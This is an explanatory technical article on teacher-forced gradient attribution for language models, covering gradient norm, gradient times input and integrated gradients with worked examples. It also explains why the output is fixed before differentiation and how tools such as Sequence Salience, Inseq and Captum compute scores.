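# Teacher-forced gradient attribution in autoregressive language models: why the output is fixed, and what the explanation then means

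## What are autoregressive generation, teacher forcing and gradient attribution?

Teacher-forced gradient attribution is a method for explaining the output of a language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user holds a prompt and a piece of output text fixed and chooses a position in the output. The method then scores every earlier token by how strongly it influences the model's prediction at that position. The scores are derivatives, or are calculated from derivatives, which measure how the prediction responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a token. In ordinary use, the output is not fixed, because the model generates each token and then continues from it. This difference causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the scores.

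### From tokens to probabilities

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. The model has a finite vocabulary of tokens and stores an embedding for each one, a vector of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the dominant architecture. A stack of layers updates these vectors with information from the surrounding text, and a last matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each candidate next token. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

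$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell_w)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the context "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.49, so "all" gets a probability of 3.32 / 7.49 = 0.44 and the others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, a token's probability can fall while its logit stays the same.

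To generate text, the model selects a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. In the example, the first step yields "all". The model then computes a new distribution from "So long and thanks for all", and the second step yields "the". This is autoregressive generation, also called free-running generation when the model's own choices are fed back as input. The selection rule may be greedy (always take the most probable token) or random (draw in proportion to probability). Under random sampling, roughly one run in three would start with "the" instead of "all". Its second step would begin from "So long and thanks for the", with different probabilities for everything that follows.

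Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for an output of $n$ tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole output as a product with one factor per step, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is exact. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.5, the two-token output has probability 0.22, and its log-probability is −0.82 − 0.69 = −1.51. Each term depends on the earlier output tokens, but the formula does not require the model to have chosen them, so we can compute the sum for any text, including text the model would almost never write.

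### Teacher forcing, in training and afterwards

The term "teacher forcing", for feeding a network such a text, comes from Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Williams and Zipser describe a technique, already in frequent use, that replaces a unit's actual output with "the teacher signal" in the computation that follows, as quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*

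The tutorial's example is a text that begins with "Mary". Suppose the untrained network outputs "a" instead. If "a" becomes the next input, the network is off track from the first word, and the training procedure penalises it for every word after that. With teacher forcing, the procedure records the error but feeds in "Mary" instead of "a". As Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Professor Forcing*, there is no correct text to supply once training ends, so the network's own predictions serve as its inputs during sampling.

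Large language models learn in the same way. At each position, the training procedure gives the model the correct tokens so far and computes a loss, the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. It then adds the correct token to the context, whatever the model predicted. The average loss over a text is the sum above, negated and divided by the number of tokens.

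Transformers made teacher forcing much faster. A recurrent network needs its state from step 9 before it can compute step 10, even when the whole text is known in advance. In a transformer, positions exchange information only through attention, a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, and each layer can compute all positions at once. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, show how a mask blocks information from later positions. The mask sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The prediction after "So long and" therefore cannot draw on "thanks", although "thanks" is in the same input. One pass over a known text yields the model's distribution at every position. Free-running generation has to proceed one step at a time, since the input to the second step does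 not exist until the first step has finished.

Explanation uses teacher forcing without training the model, so the weights don't change. The target output is the fixed text whose score needs explaining. The target token is the token selected within that text, and the output prefix is everything in the text before the target token, which the model receives as input. Teacher forcing here means only that the model receives the given output prefix at every step instead of the tokens it would generate itself.

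Often the two coincide, because the given text is the model's own earlier output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines its task for exactly this case: a model generates a sequence from an input, and the question is which parts of the input influenced it. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, present a software library that handles both cases. By default it first generates an output and then goes back over it step by step to compute the scores. If the user supplies a text, the library skips the generation and constrains the model to the supplied tokens. The second stage works on settled text in either case, so "teacher" is a slightly misleading word for what may be a transcript of the pupil. (Whether it matters who wrote the text is a separate question.)

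### Three scores from one gradient

Tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", so one cannot differentiate with respect to them. Gradient attribution instead differentiates with respect to their embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers and can vary continuously. Let $f$ be the scored quantity, for instance the logit of the target token, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ has one entry per coordinate of the embedding, giving the rate at which $f$ changes as that coordinate changes. These entries must then be combined into a single score for the token.

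The gradient norm is the length of this vector:

$$\text{score}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the gradient norm from gradient times input. The norm measures sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in the input would change the output. Gradient times input approximates how much each token contributes to the value of $f$ by treating the network as linear around the actual input and taking each token's share of the linear part.

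Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient by an average. It starts from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

A made-up model with two input tokens and two-dimensional embeddings shows how the three methods differ. Let the embeddings be $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (3, -1)$, and let $f = a_1 b_1 + 4 b_2$, so $f = 6 - 4 = 2$. The product imitates attention, where one token's vector multiplies another's. The gradient is $(b_1, 0) = (3, 0)$ with respect to $a$ and $(a_1, 4) = (2, 4)$ with respect to $b$. Along the straight line from a zero baseline to the actual embeddings, the gradient entries that come from the product grow linearly from zero to these values, so their averages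 are half as large. The average gradients are therefore $(1.5, 0)$ for $a$ and $(1, 4)$ for $b$.

| Method | Token $a$ | Token $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 4.47 | – |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The norm ranks $b$ first because $f$ reacts strongly to its second coordinate. The other two methods rank $a$ first but give $b$ scores of opposite sign. Gradient times input assigns the full product of 6 to each token, so its scores add up to 8, although $f$ is 2. Integrated gradients splits the product evenly, and its scores sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = 2$. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists this property, called completeness, among the method's main advantages.

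Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, though, so it does not settle which scores to believe. Setting $b$ to zero in the toy model lowers $f$ from 2 to 0, so by that test $b$ was helping, yet its integrated-gradients score is negative. Gradient times input gives the exact effect of deleting each token here (6 for $a$, 2 for $b$), but only because this $f$ is linear in each token taken alone.

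The usual argument for integrated gradients is that real networks saturate, meaning that an input can matter a great deal while the gradient at that input is close to zero. Take a single token with embedding $(2, 1)$ and let $f$ be the sum of its coordinates, capped at 1. The sum is 3, which is past the cap, so small changes to the embedding don't change $f$, and both the gradient norm and gradient times input are zero. But $f$ is 1 with the token and 0 at the zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the embedding, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ for the first third of the way and zero afterwards, so its average is $(1/3, 1/3)$. Integrated gradients therefore gives the token a score of $2/3 + 1/3 = 1$, which equals the change in $f$.

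A drawback of integrated gradients is that its scores depend on the baseline, an input meant to represent absent or neutral content. For text, it is not clear what that input should be. Bau Lab lists zero vectors, padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text among the options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

### From a row of scores to a matrix

A classifier reads a text and returns one label, so an explanation of its decision is a single row with one score per input token. Explaining one next-token prediction, such as the word after "Beats Music is owned by", also gives a single row. A longer output needs a row for each of its tokens, and together these rows make a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input $i$ for output token $j$. Each output token becomes part of the context for later ones, so with $m$ prompt tokens, the $t$-th output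 token has $m + t - 1$ possible influences. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) instead explains the sum of the output tokens' log-probabilities, which gives a single row with one score per prompt token for the entire answer.

Sarti and colleagues print a full matrix of gradient-times-input scores for a translation from English into Dutch. The model, M2M-100, translated "The teacher loses her job" as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", in which *zijn* means "his". Each row below explains one Dutch token. The first five columns of scores are for the English source, and the last four are for Dutch tokens used as input.

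| Output token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

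The blank cells are there because the mask prevents any token from influencing an earlier one. The remaining cells hold 35 scores, whereas a classifier reading the same English sentence would have five.

The model mistranslated "her" as *zijn* ("his"), to which it gave a probability of 0.65. In the row of attribution scores for *zijn*, the English word "teacher" gets only 0.03, while *leraar*, the masculine Dutch noun that the model had already produced, gets 0.13. Sarti and colleagues take this as a hint that the wrong gender came through the Dutch noun, though this is only one sentence and they offer it as a way to form hypotheses. The highest score in the row belongs to "her". In these translation experiments, they reduce each token's values to one number with a norm, which discards the sign, so the high score doesn't indicate whether "her" pushed the model towards *zijn* or away from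 it.

The token *leraar* has its own row, in which "teacher" scores 0.20 and the article *De*, the model's first output token, scores 0.23. The row for *zijn* does not explain how *leraar* came to be in the output.

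## Why is the output fixed before the gradient is taken?

There are two common mathematical reasons for fixing the output, and two practical ones. A gradient requires a single number to differentiate, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the step at which the model picks a token. In practice, a transformer can also score a known text in one parallel pass, and users mostly ask about an output they have already seen. The mathematical reasons rule out differentiating the output itself, but the log-probability of a fixed text is only one of the quantities that can be differentiated instead.

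### A gradient needs one number

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a prompt, so someone has to choose a single number to differentiate. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into a number. The paper studies perturbation methods, which alter parts of the input and record the effect instead of taking gradients, but these methods also need a number. When the model's logits are available, the paper's scalarizer is the average log-probability per token of the output the model generated from the original prompt. An altered prompt is then scored by how probable it makes that output.

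If the model returns only text, they generate a new output from the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. This involves no teacher forcing, but it still needs the original output as a reference. Some of these text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task.

Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, offers similar options. According to *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), it explains the most likely decoded text by default, or the log-probability of a text that the user supplies. Users can also define their own quantity, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy needs no target token, but it does need a position in the text, and any position after the first output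 token comes with an output prefix. The expected length of the answer needs neither a target token nor a position. So the gradient must be taken of some number, and the log-probability of one text is a convenient choice because the model's probabilities already supply it.

### Averaging over all outputs gives zero

An obvious way to avoid choosing a text would be to explain all of them at once: take the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ for every possible output $y$, and average the gradients in proportion to the outputs' probabilities. This average is always zero. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the result for the parameters of a probability distribution, and the same steps work for a prompt token's embedding $x_i$:

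$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_{x_i}\, p(y \mid x) = \nabla_{x_i} \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla_{x_i} 1 = 0$$

The first equality holds because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, and the weight cancels this denominator. The second swaps the sum and the derivative, which is valid when the number of possible outputs is finite, as it is under any length limit. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to one for every prompt.

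Take the smallest case, in which the output is a single token, "yes" with probability 0.8 or "no" with probability 0.2. With two candidates, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Let $g$ be the gradient of that difference ("yes" minus "no") with respect to some prompt token's embedding. Then

$$\nabla \log p(\text{yes}) = (1 - 0.8)\,g = 0.2g, \qquad \nabla \log p(\text{no}) = -0.8g$$

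and the weighted mean is $0.8 \times 0.2g - 0.2 \times 0.8g = 0$. The gradient for "no" is four times as long, because the same shift in probability is a larger fraction of 0.2 than of 0.8. But "yes" occurs four times as often, so the two cancel.

A signed first-order score therefore explains one output relative to its alternatives. With only two possible outputs, "yes" and "no", whatever pushes the model towards "yes" pushes it away from "no", and no part of the score explains the output in general. With a full vocabulary, the gradient of the target token's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits.

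In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) examined the same subtraction in image classifiers. They compared heatmaps computed from a class's logit with those computed from its probability, whose gradient points in the same direction as that of the log-probability. For images with two likely classes, the logit heatmaps looked much alike for both classes and differed mostly in intensity. The probability heatmaps were almost complementary, as expected from $0.2g$ and $-0.8g$.

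The prompt can still have a large effect on average even though the gradients average to zero, because $g$ in the example can be arbitrarily large. Squared gradients and gradient norms don't cancel. The weighted mean of the squared gradients is $(0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64)\lVert g \rVert^2 = 0.16\lVert g \rVert^2$, and that of the norms is $0.32\lVert g \rVert$. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the squared quantity, known as the Fisher information, to attribute the whole next-token distribution. They point out that a first-order attribution of change in that distribution is zero everywhere, so the leading effect is second-order. Because such a score has no sign, it shows that a token matters but not which output it favours.

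The effects of larger changes to the prompt don't cancel either. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely under a baseline input but have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the real prompt. Integrated gradients of the log-probability then sum to $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for "yes" and $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for "no". The mean of these sums, weighted by the real prompt's probabilities, is 0.19. In general this mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, which is positive whenever they differ.

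The cancellation also depends on weighting the outputs by the model's own probabilities, but many systems sharpen the distribution before they sample. If the sampler picks "yes" 94% of the time, the mean becomes $0.94 \times 0.2g - 0.06 \times 0.8g = 0.14g$. This equals $(0.94 - 0.8)g$, so the remaining gradient is proportional to the gap between the sampler's and the model's probabilities of "yes", which is rarely what anyone wants to explain. It is more useful to weight each output's gradient by a quantity of interest, such as the output's length. The average over samples from the model then estimates the gradient of the expected length.

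### No ordinary gradient passes through the choice of a token

Suppose we want to explain a logit at the tenth output position without fixing the text. The logit depends directly on the prompt and also on the nine tokens the model has already written. To differentiate through those tokens, we would need to know how each one changes when the prompt's embeddings change very slightly.

Under greedy selection, a small change to the input normally leaves the output tokens unchanged. The most probable token stays the most probable until the change is large enough to produce a tie, where the choice switches abruptly to another token. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same problem for artificial neurons that output either 0 or 1. Their derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at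 the threshold, so gradients "can never flow".

Random sampling contains the same jump. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) describes sampling as adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every logit, then choosing the token with the largest sum. This produces tokens with the right probabilities. Once the noise is fixed, the procedure is deterministic, and each token is again the result of taking a maximum.

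With two tokens we can use simpler noise. We draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and write "yes" if $u$ is below the probability of "yes". Raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.81 changes the token only if $u$ falls between those values, which happens in about one draw in a hundred. So the derivative of the token with respect to the probability is zero for almost every draw. Averaging these derivatives also gives zero, even though the long-run frequency of "yes" rises by exactly as much as its probability.

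According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), one may swap the derivative and the average only if the result is a continuous function of the parameter for every value of the noise, a condition that fails here. He and Wu (2026) add in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that, for common discrete variables, no set of weights makes the ordinary derivative exact for every differentiable function.

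This obstacle arises only when differentiating through individual tokens. The frequency of "yes" is a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings, so it has a derivative. Fixing the text avoids the obstacle by treating the written tokens as constants, so ordinary backpropagation can handle every remaining operation between the prompt and the target token's score.

### Relaxed tokens change the model

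Another response is to replace the discrete choice with a smooth one. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) keep the random noise but replace the maximum with a softmax. For candidate tokens with probabilities $\pi_v$ and noise terms $n_v$, the relaxed sample is a set of weights

$$w_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_v + n_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((\log \pi_u + n_u)/\tau\big)}$$

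where the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to a single choice. In a language model, the next input would then be a blend of token embeddings in these proportions. The table applies the formula to the two-token example, for a draw in which both tokens happen to receive the same noise.

| Temperature | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" | Derivative of the "yes" weight with respect to the logit difference |
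|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

As the blend approaches a real token, the gradient shrinks toward zero again. It stays large mainly in the rare draws where the noise brings the two tokens close to a tie, and in those draws it can reach 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. Jang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Low temperatures give nearly discrete samples but highly variable gradients, while high temperatures give less discrete samples and less variable gradients. At any temperature above zero, the relaxed samples differ from real ones.

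With relaxation, the gradient includes an effect that a fixed text leaves out, because a change to an early relaxed token alters the prefix at every later step. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026), which uses an autoregressive model to search for solutions to optimisation problems, backpropagates through an entire relaxed sequence and so captures this effect. According to the same paper, however, a fractional solution can score well while corresponding to no good discrete solution.

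A similar worry for language models is that giving a model a blend of 80% "yes" and 20% "no" is different from giving it "yes" four times out of five and "no" otherwise. *Soft Thinking* (2025) deliberately uses such blends as intermediate reasoning steps and reports better accuracy. But it also notes that these models were trained only on discrete tokens, so blends are unfamiliar input and can make generation unstable or cause it to collapse, especially over long chains. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) presents this as less of a concern, arguing that a weighted average of token embeddings stays within the model's original input space.

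That reassurance seems too weak for attribution. A point can lie between familiar embeddings without the network having learned anything sensible about it. And even a network that handled blends gracefully need not respond to them as it would to either token. (Integrated gradients has a milder version of this problem, since its path also runs through vectors that belong to no token, but the path at least ends at the real input.)

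Straight-through estimators use a real token in the forward pass, so the text is genuine, but in the backward pass they replace the derivative of the discrete choice with that of a smooth function. The resulting gradient belongs to a computation that did not take place. He and Wu note that the basic version is unbiased when the later computation is linear, and that a refinement called ReinMax is also unbiased when it is quadratic. They expect little bias wherever low-degree polynomials approximate the later computation well, which is a strong assumption for a transformer when its input switches from one token to another.

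Relaxations can still be a good choice for training, where an approximate gradient only has to lead to a better model. Jang and colleagues used continuous samples in training and switched back to discrete ones for evaluation. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) trains language models on blended tokens and finds that ordinary discrete generation usually works best afterwards. In attribution, the gradient is the final result. No discrete stage follows, so if the gradient describes an altered model, the procedure will not reveal the error.

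### Speed, and the question a user asks

Fixing the text also saves time. One forward pass gives the log-probability of every output token, and one backward pass gives the gradient for whichever token the user selects. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) present a visual tool that generates a response, feeds it back in teacher-forcing mode and shows the attribution scores as a heatmap. They chose gradient norm and gradient times input because each needs only a single inference call per example, and an interactive tool has to respond quickly.

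But the speed is only a convenience. A program could pause after generating each token, differentiate that token's score, then continue, and get the same attribution scores up to rounding error. One can also take gradients for a fixed text in a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time.

The user's question is a better reason to fix the output, though not a mathematical one. Tenney and colleagues give the example of a developer whose prompt asks a model to recommend dishes. The model calls the Quiche Lorraine "worth trying" for a diner who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. The developer selects that sentence, and the heatmap highlights the analysis of an onion soup in one of the prompt's worked examples. According to that analysis, the diner dislikes onions, but the next line of the example is "You have to try it." This seems to be a copying mistake, so the developer corrects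 the line and runs the test again.

The fixed output is the right object here because the developer wants to know where one particular bad sentence came from. The heatmap gave only a possible cause to investigate, and Tenney and colleagues caution that most such methods do not causally predict what a model will do. Attributing a single response also cannot show how often the prompt produces recommendations that ignore a diner's restrictions. That frequency depends on the distribution of outputs, so measuring it requires generating many of them.

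## How are the scores computed, step by step?

The server behind Sequence Salience, the Google tool from the menu example, handles separate requests to generate a response, split a text into tokens, and compute the scores. It computes the scores from a prompt, a target output and a target mask, which is a list of zeros and ones that selects the target tokens. Tenney and colleagues include a short, simplified version of the scoring code in an appendix.

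### From text to scores

The program joins the prompt and the target output into one sequence and looks up each token's embedding. It runs the transformer once over the whole sequence to get logits at every position. From these it computes a loss at each position, the negative log-probability of the next token in the text. It multiplies the losses by the target mask to zero out all but those of the selected tokens, then backpropagates the sum to the embeddings. This yields one gradient vector per input token, and the vector's length is the token's score.

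```
salience(prompt, output, mask):
    tokens = prompt followed by output
    inputs = tokens without the last one
    labels = tokens without the first one
    E      = embeddings of inputs
    logits = transformer(E)
    for each position i:
        loss[i] = -log( softmax(logits[i])[labels[i]] )
    total  = sum over i of mask[i] * loss[i]
    G      = gradient of total with respect to E
    return length of G[i] for each position i
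```

The lines that define `inputs` and `labels` shift the text by one position, because the logits at each position are scores for the following token. The table shows the shift for the earlier example, with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and the output "all the".

| Position | Input | Label | Mask to explain "all" | Mask to explain "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So | long | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | long | and | 0 | 0 |
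| 3 | and | thanks | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | thanks | for | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | for | all | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | all | the | 0 | 1 |

The loss for "all" is at position 5, where the input is the last token of the prompt. The loss for "the" is at position 6. If a programmer aligned the mask with the inputs instead of the labels, the 1 meant for "all" would be at position 6. The program would then return a plausible heatmap for "the", and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

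The target mask only determines which losses count, and the model still receives the whole input. A separate attention mask blocks information from later positions, so text after the target token cannot affect the prediction of that token. When the target is "all", the word "all" is still in the input at position 6, but its score is exactly zero because the prediction at position 5 cannot depend on it.

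Using the loss instead of the log-probability leaves a gradient norm unchanged but reverses the sign of gradient times input. A token that supports the target would get a negative score unless the program negates the result.

The salience function in the appendix takes the gradient at layer 0, the embeddings, though the hook it uses can intercept the vectors after any layer. The choice of layer matters because after the first layer of attention, the vector at the position of "thanks" also holds information from "So long and", so a score for that vector would not be a score for "thanks" alone.

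Taking the norm discards the direction of the influence. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* shows this in its menu example. After the developer corrects the faulty line about onion soup, the model gives a suitable recommendation, but the heatmap looks much the same as before, with the prompt's worked examples about as salient for the good recommendation as for the bad one. A developer can use the heatmap to find the right lines, but must still read them to see whether they are faulty.

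### Which paths the gradient includes

A prompt token can influence a later prediction by several routes, and backpropagation follows some of them but not others. Let $x$ be the embedding of a prompt token, $e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}$ the embeddings of the output prefix, and $f$ the scored quantity at output position $t$. If the output tokens could vary smoothly with the prompt, the full derivative would be

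$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_s}\,\frac{de_s}{dx}$$

Teacher forcing treats every $e_s$ as a constant, so backpropagation returns only the first term. The second term stands for the prompt's effect on which tokens the model writes. (For real tokens the derivative $de_s/dx$ is zero or undefined, so the formula shows what is missing without offering a way to compute it.)

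The first term still includes more than the prompt's direct effect on the target. At each output position, the transformer computes hidden states (the intermediate vectors in its layers) from the token at that position and, through attention, from everything before it, including the prompt. Later positions then use these hidden states. The prompt therefore also affects the target through the output prefix positions, even though the tokens there are fixed, and the gradient includes all of these paths.

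A toy model with single numbers in place of vectors shows the two routes by which an input $x$ affects the score. Let the hidden state at the only output position be $h = e + 2x$, where $e$ represents the output token, and let the scored quantity be $f = x + 3h$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $1 + 3 \times 2 = 7$. The direct route contributes 1 and the route through the hidden state contributes 6, but the program reports only the total. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $e$ is 3.

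Suppose $x = 1$ and $e = 2$, so $h = 4$ and $f = 13$. Editing the prompt changes $x$ to 1.5 and leads the model to write a different token, with $e = 5$. Then $h = 8$ and $f = 25.5$, an increase of 12.5. The gradient accounts for $7 \times 0.5 = 3.5$ of this. The remaining $3 \times (5 - 2) = 9$ comes from the new token and is not included in the prompt's score.

The same division applies to another of Tenney and colleagues' examples. The developer adds two principles to the menu prompt, and the second tells the model to be clear about whether a dish suits a diner's dietary restriction. The model writes a short analysis of the dish and then the recommendation "Not suitable for you". In the heatmap for the recommendation, the second principle and the model's analysis are about equally salient.

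The principle's score includes its effect on the hidden states at the positions of the analysis, but not any effect it had on the wording of the analysis. If the principle led the model to mention eggs, and that mention led to "Not suitable for you", the word "eggs" gets the credit for that step.

A program has to reprocess the whole text for gradients to reach the prompt. During generation, a transformer usually caches the attention vectors of earlier positions and processes only the newest token. If a program backpropagated through that last step alone and treated the cache as constant, the prompt would receive no gradient, because it affects that step only through the cache.

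### Several target tokens at once

When a user selects a whole sentence, the mask has a 1 for each of its tokens. The program adds up the losses for these tokens and backpropagates once. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each input token gets the sum of the vectors it would have received from each target token separately. The program takes the norm only after this summing, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The table shows this for one input token and two target tokens.

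| Gradient from first target | Gradient from second target | One pass: norm of the sum | Two passes: sum of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 5 | 7 |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, a small shift in the input token's first coordinate makes one target token more probable and the other less probable at the same rate, so their joint probability doesn't change, to first order. Zero is therefore the right score for how sensitive the whole phrase is to this input token, but it doesn't show that individual words in the phrase depend on it.

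Exact cancellation is probably rare when embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but partial cancellation should be common. If the gradients for sixteen target tokens each have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, a single pass gives a norm of 4, while the norms from separate passes sum to 16. If all sixteen gradients point in the same direction, both methods give 16. The single pass therefore favours input tokens with a consistent effect over those that affect each target token differently.

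Gradient times input is linear in the gradient, so the scores from separate rows add up exactly to the result of the single pass, which isn't true of gradient norms. With the embedding (2, 1), the gradients in the last row give scores of 6 and −6, which add up to 0 whether the program sums before or after multiplying. The scores still cancel in the total, but the separate rows show where the zero came from.

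Improbable tokens also tend to dominate the sum. In the "yes" or "no" example, the less probable answer had the larger gradient. By the same rule, a token with probability 0.999 contributes only $0.001g$. A heatmap for a selected sentence may therefore mostly reflect the few words that could easily have been different.

### Adding scores over words and sentences

A long prompt can contain thousands of tokens, many of them fragments of words, so Sequence Salience can also group the input into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs. A segment's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the program takes the norm of each token's gradient before adding. When a user selects several target tokens, the program instead adds their gradients before taking the norm. For example, two input tokens with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0) give their segment a score of 6, but if two target tokens produce those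 gradients at a single input token, the gradients cancel and the input token's score is 0. A user who works at the sentence level gets both kinds of sum in the same heatmap.

Summing norms favours long segments. A sentence of thirty tokens that score 0.1 each gets 3, while a two-token heading whose tokens score 1 each gets 2. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look more important than they are, partly because they take up more of the screen when highlighted. From informal use, they judge that this is not a major problem, because short segments such as punctuation don't receive high scores and the important segments are still easy to spot. This suggests that readers aren't overlooking short segments with high scores, but it is weak evidence against a bias in the sums, because such a bias would also give short segments low totals. Dividing by the number of tokens would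 remove the advantage of length, but a single decisive word in a long sentence would then add little to the sentence's score.

The order of operations also matters when a tokenizer splits a word into fragments. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which may become "Expl" and "anation". Their library, Inseq, can chain two steps, first merging the fragments' vectors into one vector for the word and then reducing that vector to a single number. If the merge is a sum and the reduction is a norm, opposite vectors cancel, but if the norms are taken first, both fragments count toward the word's score.

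### One masked pass or a full matrix

Each row of a full matrix requires its own backward pass, with a single 1 in the mask. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 backward passes instead of one. They can share a single forward pass if the program keeps the intermediate values in memory. Integrated gradients multiplies the number of passes because it computes a gradient at every step along its path. With 50 steps per token, the full matrix takes 10,000 forward and backward passes.

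The single masked pass takes less compute because it never computes the separate rows, which can't be recovered from its result. A common compromise is to compute only the rows of interest. In *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) recommend setting a start and an end position when the question concerns one spot in the output, such as a pronoun in a translation.

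### How Inseq and Captum do it

Inseq and Captum produce a row of scores for each output token. Both generate an output text only when the user supplies none, according to Inseq's *Models* and Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* reference pages. By default, Captum then generates up to 25 tokens without random sampling.

| | Sequence Salience | Inseq | Captum, gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity differentiated by default | Summed loss of the selected tokens | Probability of each output token | Log-probability of each output token |
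| Result | One row per selection | One row per output token | One row per output token, plus their sum |
| Scores for earlier output tokens | Yes | Yes for decoder-only models, optional for encoder–decoder models | No |
| From a vector to one score | Norm, or gradient times input | Norm, then division so that each row sums to one | Signed sum |

The biggest difference between the two types of model is whether Inseq scores the output prefix by default. A decoder-only model, the type behind most current chatbots, processes the prompt and the output as one sequence, and Inseq scores the earlier output tokens by default. An encoder–decoder model, such as the English–Dutch translator in the earlier example, processes the source text in a separate network, and the user has to switch on the scores for the output prefix. Inseq's documentation warns that without these scores, the result leaves out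 part of the input and so doesn't correctly reflect the input's overall importance.

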